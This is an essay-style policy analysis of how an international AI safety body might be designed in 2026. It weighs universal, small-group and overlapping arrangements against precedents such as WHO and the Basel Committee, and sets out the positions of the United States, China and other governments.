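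The other members could afford to replace the two largest payers. Suppose the body costs $100 million a year and divides the bill as the UN does, with about 22% from the United States and 20% from China. The remaining shares add up to 58%, so if neither country joins, each member would pay 1 ÷ 0.58 = 1.72 times as much. Germany's bill would rise from about $5.7 million to just under $10 million, which a rich government could easily afford. Without the two countries, access to the models would be a bigger problem than funding.

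### Governments' positions on an AI body in 2026

The broadest forum so far is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN opened in Geneva on 6 July 2026. All 193 member states could take part. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks on Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that 111 of the countries present had never joined a discussion on AI before. The two-day meeting was held to discuss rules, not to draft a treaty, according to GDN Online. The United States sent a White House adviser, who emphasised adoption and economic growth. The next session is in New York in May 2027, and Brookings notes that the General Assembly has not yet provided for later sessions.

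The following week, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). People's Daily Online lists China, Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the members. No Western country joined. Participants in a Brookings discussion said that few African countries had joined and that the launch was more an optics exercise than a set of clear commitments.

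Chinese officials present WAICO as a platform for cooperation on innovation, which suggests that it will not inspect or penalise anyone. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, examined its design a month before the signing. They found that it had a name, a host city and a statement of purpose, but no settled budget or voting rules. Its planned membership set it apart, because any sovereign state could join without endorsing democracy or human rights. Its agenda put development first.

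Guey and colleagues, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared WAICO with 14 other AI agreements and institutions. They scored how much each one emphasised certain principles and combined the scores as follows:

*orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)*

WAICO scored +2, the UN's dialogue and scientific panel 0, the network of government AI institutes −1 and the EU's AI Act −2. The ranking is plausible, but the formula treats development and safety as opposites. A body that strongly prioritised both would score 0, the same as one that prioritised neither, even though the two would be very different organisations for a government to join. WAICO's score reflects its stated plans because it had not yet done anything.

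In September, the leaders calling for control of frontier AI asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Those tasks resemble WHO's standard-setting and emergency meetings. They also wanted the institution to "enable verification", which goes further than WHO because someone would have to check what governments or developers reported. Neither the United States nor China signed, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). Britain, France, India and Japan were also missing from the first list of signatories that the President of the Republic of Finland published, although others could still sign.

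Two days later, on 23 September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI addressed the UN Security Council at a meeting France had convened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing (ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026)). Sam Altman of OpenAI called for international standards, fast incident reporting and secure channels for sharing information about safety incidents. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) reports that both companies had released new models in the week since calling for a slower pace.

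The US government refused, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". President Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques that force countries to take sides and promoted open models, which many Chinese developers release, but he did not propose a common regulator either. Britain was more favourable. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said Britain would use its leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek a single set of global standards.

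The AI companies asked for common rules, and their own government refused. The tobacco industry, by contrast, secretly worked against WHO's efforts to control smoking. Other governments can hold the AI companies to their public support for common rules, though the companies may prefer mild international standards to strict national ones.

Guterres made the most specific request on 23 November, at a summit in Barbados. He asked governments to begin talks on a framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing, basic transparency, independent oversight of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. He called for the framework within a year (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common baselines for frontier systems (Xinhua's *UN chief calls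 for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

A year is very short for an agreement with legal force. WHO's constitution took 21 months to enter into force after 61 states signed it in July 1946, even though the Second World War had just ended and there was little disagreement about the need for a health agency. Guterres also leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to persuade governments to meet a deadline that someone else set. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) treats the choice of the next Secretary-General as critical for AI governance. A voluntary framework by late 2027 is more realistic. Interest is high, as 135 leaders raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, compared with three in 2017, according to *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity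 to respond* (Global Issues, 2026).

### The case for a universal body

The main argument for including every state is that governments are more likely to accept advice from an organisation in which they have a say. In WHO's Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India. Poorer states have used their numbers to help pass the code on baby formula over American opposition, and to turn Indonesia's complaint about flu viruses into a negotiation that produced contracts with vaccine makers. If only rich countries had been members, Indonesia would have had to ask one of them to raise the issue.

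They also get practical help. WHO's regional office for the Americas runs a fund through which about forty countries and territories buy vaccines together, so a small island can get the same prices and reliable supply as a large buyer. Barbados has a similar problem with AI. Its prime minister, Mia Mottley, wants the power to cut off a developer's models in an emergency, and said this "has to be a condition of the sale". A developer could ignore that demand from Barbados alone, but would find it harder to ignore forty countries buying together.

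Those at the Barbados summit also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, so that every country would have some computing power (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The pools would help with safety as well as development. That month, the UN Scientific Panel reported that models can be less safe in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. People who speak those languages are best placed to find the failures, but they need computers and training.

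With equal votes, however, the 130 or so states that can form a two-thirds majority in WHO's Assembly may together pay only a few percent of its dues. They can outvote the largest contributors, who can then leave, as the United States did. The Montreal Protocol on ozone reduces this risk by requiring a two-thirds majority that includes most developing countries and most developed ones. An AI body could similarly require a majority of all members and a majority of those with frontier developers. But because so few countries have frontier developers, the United States and China might each have a veto.

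Universal membership also leaves out Taiwan, because the UN does not recognise it as a state. China has blocked it from observing WHO's Assembly since 2017. Taiwanese health officials wrote to WHO about the Wuhan outbreak on 31 December 2019, and American officials still complain that WHO ignored them. Excluding Taiwan would be at least as awkward for an AI body, since a Taiwanese company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips.

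### The case for a small group

A few states and developers could act much faster than a body of 193 countries, and they already have the information. They could also share details of dangerous capabilities that no government would send to all 193. In July, Altman proposed a forum led by the United States that would include other governments and independent experts.

Banking offers a good precedent. In 1974 the central banks of about a dozen rich countries set up the Basel Committee, which has no power to make law. In 1988 it published a rule on how much capital banks should hold against losses, and more than 100 countries eventually adopted some version of it. Many of them had no seat on the committee, but their banks wanted to do business with banks in the countries that did.

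Like the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an AI group could start small and expand later, but it might first write weak rules that suited its founders' companies. The committee's rules let many large banks hold too little capital before the financial crisis of 2008, and the countries that had written them were home to many of those banks. The committee brought in China, India, Brazil and others in 2009.

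Chesterman and Hall object that Altman's proposal does not mention the UN, and they would start instead with a coalition of capable middle powers such as Britain, France, India, Japan, Singapore and the Gulf states. They expect to need the United States and China eventually but don't want either to delay the start. They also see the problem as "primarily" one of public authority over private companies rather than East against West. The Security Council session only partly supports this view, because the companies there asked for standards and a government refused.

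According to Brookings, the United States has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. A small group led by the United States would therefore have access to most of the frontier, but China would see it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. A small coalition of middle powers would look more neutral, but its members would have only about 10% of the computing power.

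### The case for several overlapping bodies

Governments could also divide the tasks among several organisations. States that refuse binding rules could still take part in a testing network, and if one body lost its funding, the others would carry on. Competing bodies can also try different methods. Cihon and colleagues, cited by Guey and colleagues, found in 2020 that dividing AI governance among many forums has real drawbacks but lets them experiment and adapt.

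Kazakhstan shows how a state can avoid choosing between China and the United States. It is a founding member of China's WAICO, and its president signed the leaders' call in September. It also joined Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure supplies of chips and minerals. If there had been only one AI organisation, run by one of the great powers, Kazakhstan would have had to give something up.

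Think Global Health describes how governments and donors created separate funds and initiatives when they judged WHO unable or unwilling to do something. As a result, WHO is supposed to coordinate a system that it neither controls nor finances. A health ministry may have to write separate reports for several donors about the same clinic. The same arrangement in AI would burden small governments most, because they might have only two or three officials to cover every meeting.

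Overlap causes far fewer problems when the bodies use compatible measurements. China and the United States each made their own antibody standard for Covid-19, and scientists could still convert between them. AI bodies could agree to run a few of the same tests on the same open models, even if they agreed on nothing else. One speaker at the Brookings discussion said the UN's best role was to bring existing institutions together, like an orchestra's conductor, without writing new frameworks itself.

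This is the most likely outcome, since most of the bodies already exist. It is also acceptable if one of them keeps an account of the evidence that all states can use. The greater danger is two closed systems, one American and one Chinese, with tests that nobody can compare.

### What a body could do without the United States or China

| | Without the United States | Without China | Without either |
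|---|---|---|---|
| Shared evidence | Largely possible | Largely possible | Possible, with less data on the newest models |
| Common measurement | Depends on American developers' consent | Possible, including for Chinese open models | Possible for open models; otherwise depends on developers |
| Minimum requirements | Only through sales to member countries | Could cover most frontier developers | Only through sales to member countries |

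Shared evidence needs the least from governments. Scientists can join a panel as individuals even if their government opposes it, and much of the research is public. States also use evidence from bodies they do not control. According to participants at the Brookings discussion, the risk categories in the international safety reports (misuse, malfunction and systemic risk) now appear in Chinese AI law.

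For common measurement, developers' willingness to cooperate matters more than whether their government is a member. Britain's AI institute has tested leading American models with their safeguards off because the companies allowed it. An international body could get the same access, but the US government could take it away. After that government delayed the release of an American frontier model in the summer of 2026, many members of Pax Silica want assurances that they can keep using such models. Open models are a more secure starting point because the body wouldn't need permission to test them.

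The US government may not object to measurement itself. Kratsios rejected a new governance structure, but the American AI institute took part in the joint tests with its foreign counterparts and has agreements to evaluate several developers' models before release. A Chinese government research academy has invited organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. A technical project with no authority over anyone could probably attract both countries sooner than an agency could.

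Minimum requirements would be the hardest to establish. Countries other than the United States and China account for more than half of the world economy, so a rule on which models companies may sell there would matter to every large developer. President Macron has suggested making market access conditional on the principles of the Paris Call. But the US government might retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies.

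A sales rule would also not cover a model that a developer in California or Hangzhou uses only internally, or one that an army uses. If such a model escaped its developer's control or was stolen, it could still harm countries that had never allowed its sale. Only the government where the developer is based can require safeguards for these models, so a body without the two leading states could protect its members from some dangerous products but not from the most dangerous development work.

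An international AI safety body should make it easy for absent states to join later. When the Soviet bloc returned to WHO, it had to pay only a token amount for most of the years it had missed. The AI body could likewise keep seats for the United States and China, and in the meantime send them its drafts and test results and invite their scientists.
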